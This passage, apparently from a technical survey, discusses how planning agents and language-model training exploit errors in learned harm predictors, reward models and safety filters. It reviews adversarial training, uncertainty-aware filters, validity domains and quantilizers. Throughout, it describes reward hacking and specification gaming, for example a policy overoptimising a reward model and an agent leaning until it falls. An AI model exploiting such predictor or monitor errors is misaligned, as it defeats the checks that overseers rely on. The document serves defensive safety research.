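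In both cases, the weakness may have existed before the repair, unused because an easier one was available. Researchers can check by trying the new attack on the old model. In the nine-round Go experiment, later attackers also beat earlier versions of the defender, so most of what they exploited wasn't new. The same was true of the texts that fooled the last version of the injury classifier.

After developers repair one of a predictor's errors, a planner may exploit another that was there all along, which is as dangerous as a new one. Suppose a predictor wrongly accepts three harmful plans with rewards of 12, 11 and 10, and the best safe plan has a reward of 9. Once developers repair the first error, the planner picks the plan with a reward of 11. It picks the safe plan only after they have repaired all three. They don't need to find errors on harmful plans with rewards below 9, because the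 planner would never choose those plans. But an attacker who wants to do damage would still use them, so a planner can become safe well before the predictor becomes secure against attack.

Adversarial training can also damage a predictor more generally. Bukharin and colleagues got the best results with around 1,000 adversarial examples, and adding more made the resulting language model worse. They suspect the examples were too alike and the reward model began to overfit to them. Agrawal and colleagues found that large changes to the image features could sharply reduce success, probably because the changed features no longer represented the same scene.

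There is little evidence that repairs regularly create blind spots, and somewhat better evidence that they expose old ones. In either case, developers need to search for blind spots again after each repair and check that the predictor still works on ordinary plans.

### Can the trainer stay ahead of the planner?

The Go results look bad for the trainer, because attackers won with a small fraction of the defender's computation. They won even though the researchers had searched extensively for attacks, using 18 times as much computation in the nine rounds to train the attackers as to train the defender against them. An attacker needs to find only one variant that the defender can't handle.

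Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a whole population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such an experiment in another two-player game. Most of the programs trained this way were harder to exploit than a program trained alone, but a new attacker still learned to beat each one more than half the time.

However, an attacker in Go is a harsher opponent than most planners, which can often score well without exploiting errors. The original attacker otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs, so it can win only by exploiting an error. The attacker that won 81% of its games also had far more compute. It trained for about 1,400 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) against a defender that never changed, whereas a CEM planner starts afresh after 9,000 sequences. The Go experiments show that errors remain after nine rounds of repair, but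 they don't measure how often a CEM planner would find them.

Training a language model against a reward model is a closer comparison, because the training optimizes only for a high score but searches over many updates. In experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, responses improved at first and then got worse, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. With an ordinary reward model, quality peaked after 50 to 80 steps. With an adversarially trained reward model, the language model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Its best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that the search could run longer before quality fell.

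Achieving that benefit tripled the compute used, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. After two rounds, a newly trained attacker no longer succeeded, which comes closer to the definition of a closed gap than any result in Go. But the attacker used the same method each time, so the result can't rule out errors that both reward models share.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Language models trained against the most heavily hardened reward model stayed closer to their starting point, and a language model judge preferred their responses to those of models trained against the ordinary reward model.

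Developers can also retrain the reward model on the language model's own responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. In the first round, responses became worse than average once the language model had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth, they stayed above average even when it had moved that far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained with every method the researchers tried.

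Agrawal and colleagues used essentially the same method, and it failed on two of their three tasks. One possible reason for the better result here is that each round started with a search against the repaired model and added about 1,000 newly labelled comparisons. Keeping the data from all earlier rounds worked best, and it also seemed to help the Go defender retain its defences against old attacks.

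Wolf and colleagues found that starting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice. A model that had already learned to exploit the old reward model often failed to recover when they continued training it with a better one. Developers who repair a cost critic or harm classifier may therefore also have to retrain the policy from an earlier version.

All of these experiments on language models measure response quality, so the same repair could work better or worse for harm. The experiments suggest that a trainer can keep a predictor reliable against a planner whose budget is fixed and known in advance. If the developer later gives the planner ten times as many candidates or updates, the earlier tests no longer apply.

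Even with the same search budget per plan, deployed planners will together search far more than the trainer did. Suppose a developer runs the planner on 10,000 test problems after the final repair and finds no harmful plans. The developer can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If a thousand robots each make 100 plans a day, they make 100,000 plans in total, so at a failure rate just under that bound they would still make nearly 30 harmful plans a day.

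## Penalising uncertainty and limiting the search

Adversarial training fixes only the errors that a search has already found, but developers can also guard against errors they haven't found. They can raise a plan's predicted harm when the predictor's estimate seems uncertain, which helps if the wrong estimates are also uncertain. Or they can limit the search so that it seldom reaches a misjudged plan, which helps if they have a source of mostly safe plans.

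### Safety filters built on world models

A safety filter has to look beyond the next moment, because a robot arm may already be past the point where it can keep a tower of blocks from falling. The filter that Nakamura and colleagues built for the bag of sweets uses a world model for this. The model turns camera images into an internal state z and predicts the next state z′ for each possible action. A classifier ℓ(z) gives a negative score to states that are failures. In simplified form, the filter then learns a safety value

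V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

which is negative if the robot will fail whatever it does from now on. If the value of the predicted next state is above a small margin, the filter lets the proposed action through. Otherwise it substitutes the action that leads to the highest value.

The filter learns V from predicted outcomes, so it inherits the world model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car that has to avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data contained no examples of the car entering the rectangle. Given actions that steered the car into it, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

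### Treating unfamiliar outcomes as failures

Their remedy, UNISafe, makes the filter avoid outcomes that the world model can't predict reliably:

1. Train several small networks, five for the robot arms, to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each starts from different random weights.
2. Measure how far their predictions disagree. The measure leaves out the randomness that each network itself expects, so a noisy but familiar outcome doesn't count as unfamiliar.
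3. Set a threshold for the disagreement.
4. Treat every predicted transition above the threshold as a failure, just like a toppled tower.
5. Learn V again with this wider definition of failure.

The threshold in step 3 comes from conformal prediction, which Thind and colleagues also used to set a safety margin from held-out data. With 99 held-out trajectories, for example, the developer finds the level of disagreement that only 10% of each trajectory's steps exceed. The threshold is the 95th smallest of these 99 levels. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold for 90% of its steps. This limits false alarms on such trajectories, but it doesn't limit how many dangerous transitions stay below the threshold.

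In one test with the car, the training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives, yet UNISafe still detected 95% of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. A novelty score that considered only the predicted state, not the action leading to it, detected 56%. World models tend to predict familiar-looking states even after unfamiliar actions, which is also why most novelty scores failed to identify bad plans in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

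In the harder test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
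| UNISafe, counting random outcomes as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures of the unfiltered arm, but one attempt in five still failed. The version in the last row failed slightly less often, but its main drawback was that it left over a quarter of the attempts unfinished. Two methods that trained pessimistic value estimates, similar to the pessimistic cost critics of safe reinforcement learning, failed in 33% and 41% of attempts.

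The researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought down the tower in the block-stacking game Jenga, using a real robot arm. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter that did not use uncertainty.

### Confident errors

A *pessimistic estimate* has the form ĉ(a) + k·s(a), where s(a) is the predictor's uncertainty about plan a and k sets the size of the penalty. The estimate is high enough only if

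c(a) − ĉ(a) ≤ k·s(a),

so the uncertainty has to grow with the gap. Suppose an ensemble predicts a harm of 0.1 for a plan whose true harm is 0.9, and its networks differ by only 0.02. Covering the gap of 0.8 would take k = 40. But a harmless plan on which the networks also differ by 0.02 would get the same 0.8 added, and the agent would have to reject it too.

Networks that learn from the same data often make the same mistake. In the example with two variables, u and v, no network in an ensemble would receive u, so they would agree perfectly about the plans that break the limit. Searching against the pessimistic estimate can even steer the planner toward such shared errors, because the penalty removes plans on which the networks disagree and leaves the misjudged plans on which they are all too optimistic.

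In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty rises with error in Dreamer, the type of world model that UNISafe uses. On four simulated control tasks, they had the model predict 50 steps ahead and compared the predicted body positions with a simulator's. The error grew as the model predicted further ahead, but the uncertainty, measured as disagreement between five networks, didn't. It stayed low throughout when the model started from familiar states. When the model started from unfamiliar states, the uncertainty was high at first but soon dropped to the level seen with familiar ones, even though the predictions were still wrong.

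A likely reason is that the model's predictions drift back toward situations that were common in training, whatever the actions would really lead to. The networks had many training examples of those situations, so their predictions agree. The predicted rewards were also too high, probably because a trained agent's most common situations are good ones. By contrast, when world models predict positions and speeds directly, their long-range predictions become unstable outside the training data, and the disagreement rises with the error.

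UNISafe has some protection against this. V depends on the worst moment along a predicted path, so a single alarm at the start makes the filter intervene. The protection fails when errors build up from a familiar start, because no step raises an alarm.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a case where UNISafe gives no warning. They trained a world model on 1,500 ordinary drives and then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle.

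### Correcting the filter with observed errors

Cao and Bansal's own filter uses errors that the robot can observe. At every step, it measures and stores the distance between the state the world model predicted and the state inferred from the next camera image. It then draws a sphere around its next prediction, with a radius based on the recent errors, and blocks the proposed action if the lowest safety value inside the sphere is too low.

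The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, a version of conformal prediction that keeps adjusting during use. Later spheres grow if an error exceeds the current radius and can shrink otherwise. In the long run, the share of errors that exceed the radius is close to a chosen level, which was 20% in these experiments. A fixed upper limit on the radius keeps the filter from considering states too far from the prediction to be realistic.

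On the slippery car, the errors jumped as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it away in time. The researchers also did 480 runs on a real arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, replaying recorded throws that had succeeded or failed. When the world model received delayed camera images, the best of the three competing filters rescued half as many failed throws as theirs. UNISafe did well when the arm threw the tomato with a sudden jerk, which the networks flagged as unfamiliar.

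In a simulation where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate when the conditions changed. But it often classified the situation as unfamiliar, took over repeatedly and left the arm stuck. Cao and Bansal's filter had more failures but completed more tasks.

Their filter can react only after the model has made a wrong prediction in the current run. The slippery car covered some distance before it reached the obstacle, which gave the filter time to act. If the first wrong prediction leads to an injury, the filter has no earlier error to react to. Like the round-trip check, it tests only the forecast and not the classifier that evaluates it.

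Moss and colleagues use adaptive conformal inference during the search to adjust how much risk the planner accepts. The planner estimates a failure probability for each action it considers and compares it with a threshold. The threshold rises when an estimate exceeds it and falls slowly otherwise, but the planner never uses a threshold below the target. This adjustment always leaves at least one action available, whereas a fixed limit can rule out every action.

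On a navigation task with a target failure rate of 1%, the planner failed in 1% of 100 episodes, while a version with a fixed threshold failed in 66%. On a task of storing carbon dioxide underground with a target of 5%, the planner failed 5% of the time and the fixed-threshold version 69%. However, the threshold adapts to estimated failure probabilities, not observed accidents. If the network badly underestimates an action's risk, both versions will allow it, so the planner depends on the simulated failures used to train the network.

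### How much caution costs

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much needless caution a world model's internal representation forces on a filter. They sort recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions in similar internal states. If a filter makes one decision per cell, it can block a dangerous action only by blocking the whole cell. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that share a cell with a dangerous one. If 40 out of 100 safe actions do, such a filter must block at least those 40 to block every recorded dangerous action.

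They tested this on a simulated ball in a maze with a block at a random position. Each filter scores an action for danger and refuses it if the score is above a threshold. To limit the filter to accepting 2% of dangerous actions, they scored 598 dangerous actions held out of training and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. Unlike UNISafe's threshold, this one directly limits how often the filter misses a danger.

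| What the filter uses | Overlap | Dangerous actions accepted | Dangers from the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's representation | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% |
| A representation trained with safety labels added | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| A separate network trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% |

All three filters meet the 2% target within chance variation, but the first accepts 15% of the dangers that the block causes. Walls cause most of the dangers in the data, so a filter that does well on walls can meet the target even if it does poorly on the block. The world model's representation had lost nearly all information about the block. In each of 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter made the same decision for both scenes. An uncertainty penalty based on that representation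 would have failed too, because the networks would have received almost identical inputs for both scenes.

A better representation also made the filter more useful. The planner reached 72% of the reachable goals when it used the filter with the separate network, as many as with no filter, but only 39% and 32% with the other two. Collisions with the block fell from 11% of episodes to 1%, and collisions with walls from 37% to 6%. These results come from one environment and one world model.

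The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the training data. Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the limit to actions that a planner proposes. Their planner did not use the filter's scores in its search. If it used them to choose its proposals, it would favour dangerous actions that the filter misses.

### Keeping plans close to the data

A developer can forbid plans that lie too far from the training data instead of estimating uncertainty. Operations researchers call the permitted region a *validity domain*. The simplest is a box that lets each variable take any value between its lowest and highest in the data. Suppose the recorded robots moved at 0.2 metres per second when half a metre from a person and at 2 metres per second when three metres away. The box also permits 2 metres per second at half a metre, a combination that never occurred.

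The *convex hull* permits only weighted averages of recorded plans, so it excludes this combination. Zhu and Burer extend the hull by adding the predicted outcome to the description of each plan. Say the data contain acceptable plans at speeds of 1 and 3, with true harms of 0.2 and 0.6. A plan at speed 2 lies in the ordinary hull whatever its predicted harm. In the extended hull, its predicted harm must be 0.4, the average of the two true harms, so a prediction of 0.05 rules it out. With more data points, the extended hull permits a range of predictions at each speed. In Zhu and Burer's tests, the extended hull usually gave smaller prediction errors at the chosen solution than earlier validity domains.

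None of these regions protects against errors where there are data, such as DINO-WM's error about distances on Wall. A hull can also contain large areas without data. And if the data contain only slow movements, the robot can't use a fast one even if it is safe.

### Drawing plans from a trusted source

Limiting the search can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on where the predictor's errors are. Suppose developers have a *generator*, a way of producing plans that they trust, such as a model of how competent people do the task. Let p be the probability that one draw from it is a harmful plan that the predictor accepts. The planner draws n plans independently and carries out the accepted one with the best score. It can choose a misjudged plan only if it has drawn one, which happens with probability

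1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np.

With p = 1 in 10 million and n = 1,000, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000.

The bound holds even if every misjudged plan has a better score than every safe one. The earlier calculation for *k* tempting plans assumed that the predictor's errors were independent. This bound doesn't need that assumption, because the randomness comes from drawing the plans. The predictor can misjudge a whole cluster of similar plans, as long as the generator seldom produces any of them.

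The predictor still helps keep p low. If the generator produces a harmful plan once in 10,000 draws and the predictor accepts one in 1,000 of those harmful plans, p is 1 in 10 million. As with Redwood's injury filter, the relevant figure is the predictor's ordinary false negative rate, provided that the developers measure it on plans from the same generator.

A planner can also act as a *quantilizer*, which ranks the generator's plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. This makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the generator, so the risk is at most p/q. For q = 0.001, the limit is again 1 in 10,000. A planner can approximate this by drawing 100,000 plans and choosing at random among the best 100. If it took the single best of the 100,000 instead, the limit would rise to 1 in 100. Scoring more plans doesn't raise the limit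 if the planner still chooses at random from the same top fraction.

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a 2016 workshop. The paper also covers expected harm, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% has an expected harm at most 10 times the generator's, and one that chooses from the top 1% at most 100 times. Among methods that satisfy the same limit on harm, quantilizing achieves the best expected score.

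*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely fine, even though nobody has inspected the apples. A search for the most extreme apple might pick the rotten one every time.

### Why CEM and gradient search have no such bound

The np bound applies only to CEM's first round. Later rounds sample around the best-scoring plans, so a plan that was very unlikely to be sampled at first can become common.

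To see how fast this happens, suppose a plan consists of 10 numbers that the planner first draws from independent normal distributions, and that the predicted score improves steadily with their sum. In every round, CEM keeps the best 10% of a large sample and refits the average and spread of each number separately. After four rounds, the average plan's sum has risen by about 6.6 of its original standard deviations. A single draw from the starting distribution has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of landing even 6 standard deviations above the average. If a search of four rounds of 300 plans took all 1,200 draws from that distribution, about one search in 800,000 would find a plan that high.

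The cross-entropy method will move its sampling distribution even to plans where the predictor's errors are large, as long as the score keeps improving. Stopping after a few rounds limits how far the distribution moves, but the limit depends on how the scores change as well as on the number of plans.

Gradient search doesn't draw its final plan from the generator, so it is covered by a theorem of Taylor's that Carey (2019) restates in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. If an agent may choose an action that never occurs in the trusted distribution, that distribution places no limit on how bad the result can be. The same problem affects a planner that maximises a weighted sum of a plan's score and its resemblance to human behaviour. With continuous actions, any exact plan has probability zero under the generator, so the planner could choose a terrible one every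 time.

Developers of language models often limit the *KL divergence* between the trained model and its original version. This is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Because it is an average, limiting it still allows a few outputs to become vastly more likely. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples from the original model produces a divergence of about 5.9, in natural logarithms. If 1 in 10 million of the original model's outputs were harmful texts that the predictor accepts, this method would raise their share to at most 1 in 10,000, but a trained model with the same divergence could raise it to 40%.

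*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if very large errors in the learned score are common enough (heavy-tailed), a model can reach an arbitrarily high score while its divergence from the original model approaches zero. Its outputs need not be any better by the true standard. Limiting divergence does guarantee good outcomes if the errors are independent of true quality and very large ones are sufficiently rare, but a developer would have to know in advance that the errors meet both conditions.

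### What the bounds require

The generator has to be safe already. If p, the chance that a sample is a harmful plan the predictor accepts, is 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 samples will include at least one such plan 63% of the time, and the search could select it. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from, and checking one is also difficult. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10 million, developers would need about 30 million samples without such a plan, and they would have to judge the true harm of every plan the predictor accepted. If they later train the generator to produce plans with low predicted harm, p may rise, and they have to measure it again.

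The risk also adds up over many decisions. If the thousand robots in the example each make 100 plans a day, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per plan means they could carry out ten harmful plans a day. The bound is much weaker for harm that comes from combinations of actions. Suppose two actions are harmful only together, and the generator picks each of them 1% of the time, independently. It produces the harmful pair once in 10,000 tries. If those two actions have the highest scores, a quantilizer that picks each action from the top 1% produces the pair every time. Applying the quantilizer to whole plans would keep the risk to 1%. The weaker bound for combinations is probably one reason why, as MIRI reports, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

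A limit on how often the search finds rare harmful plans applies equally to rare good ones. If the generator produces a brilliant and safe plan once in 10 million draws, a search over 1,000 samples finds it at most once in 10,000 attempts. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes this point about language models that imitate people. A single sample from a model of a good person is very unlikely to contain a plan for taking over the world, and just as unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Taking the best of many samples makes both more likely.

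*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that optimising less strongly is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, not just where the score is wrong. This objection matters less for a robot whose ordinary plans are good enough than for a system that people build to find solutions they couldn't find themselves.

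The few experiments with quantilizers have had mixed results. Carey trained networks to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three games, and compared these quantilizers with networks that imitated all the demonstrations and with agents that maximised the score. The score was a flawed substitute for what the designer wanted. In a game about moving a one-legged robot forward, for example, it rewarded leaning forward, and the maximising agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximising agents in all three games. But only one quantilizer, which imitated the top 1% of demonstrations in the robot game, clearly did better than plain imitation. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.
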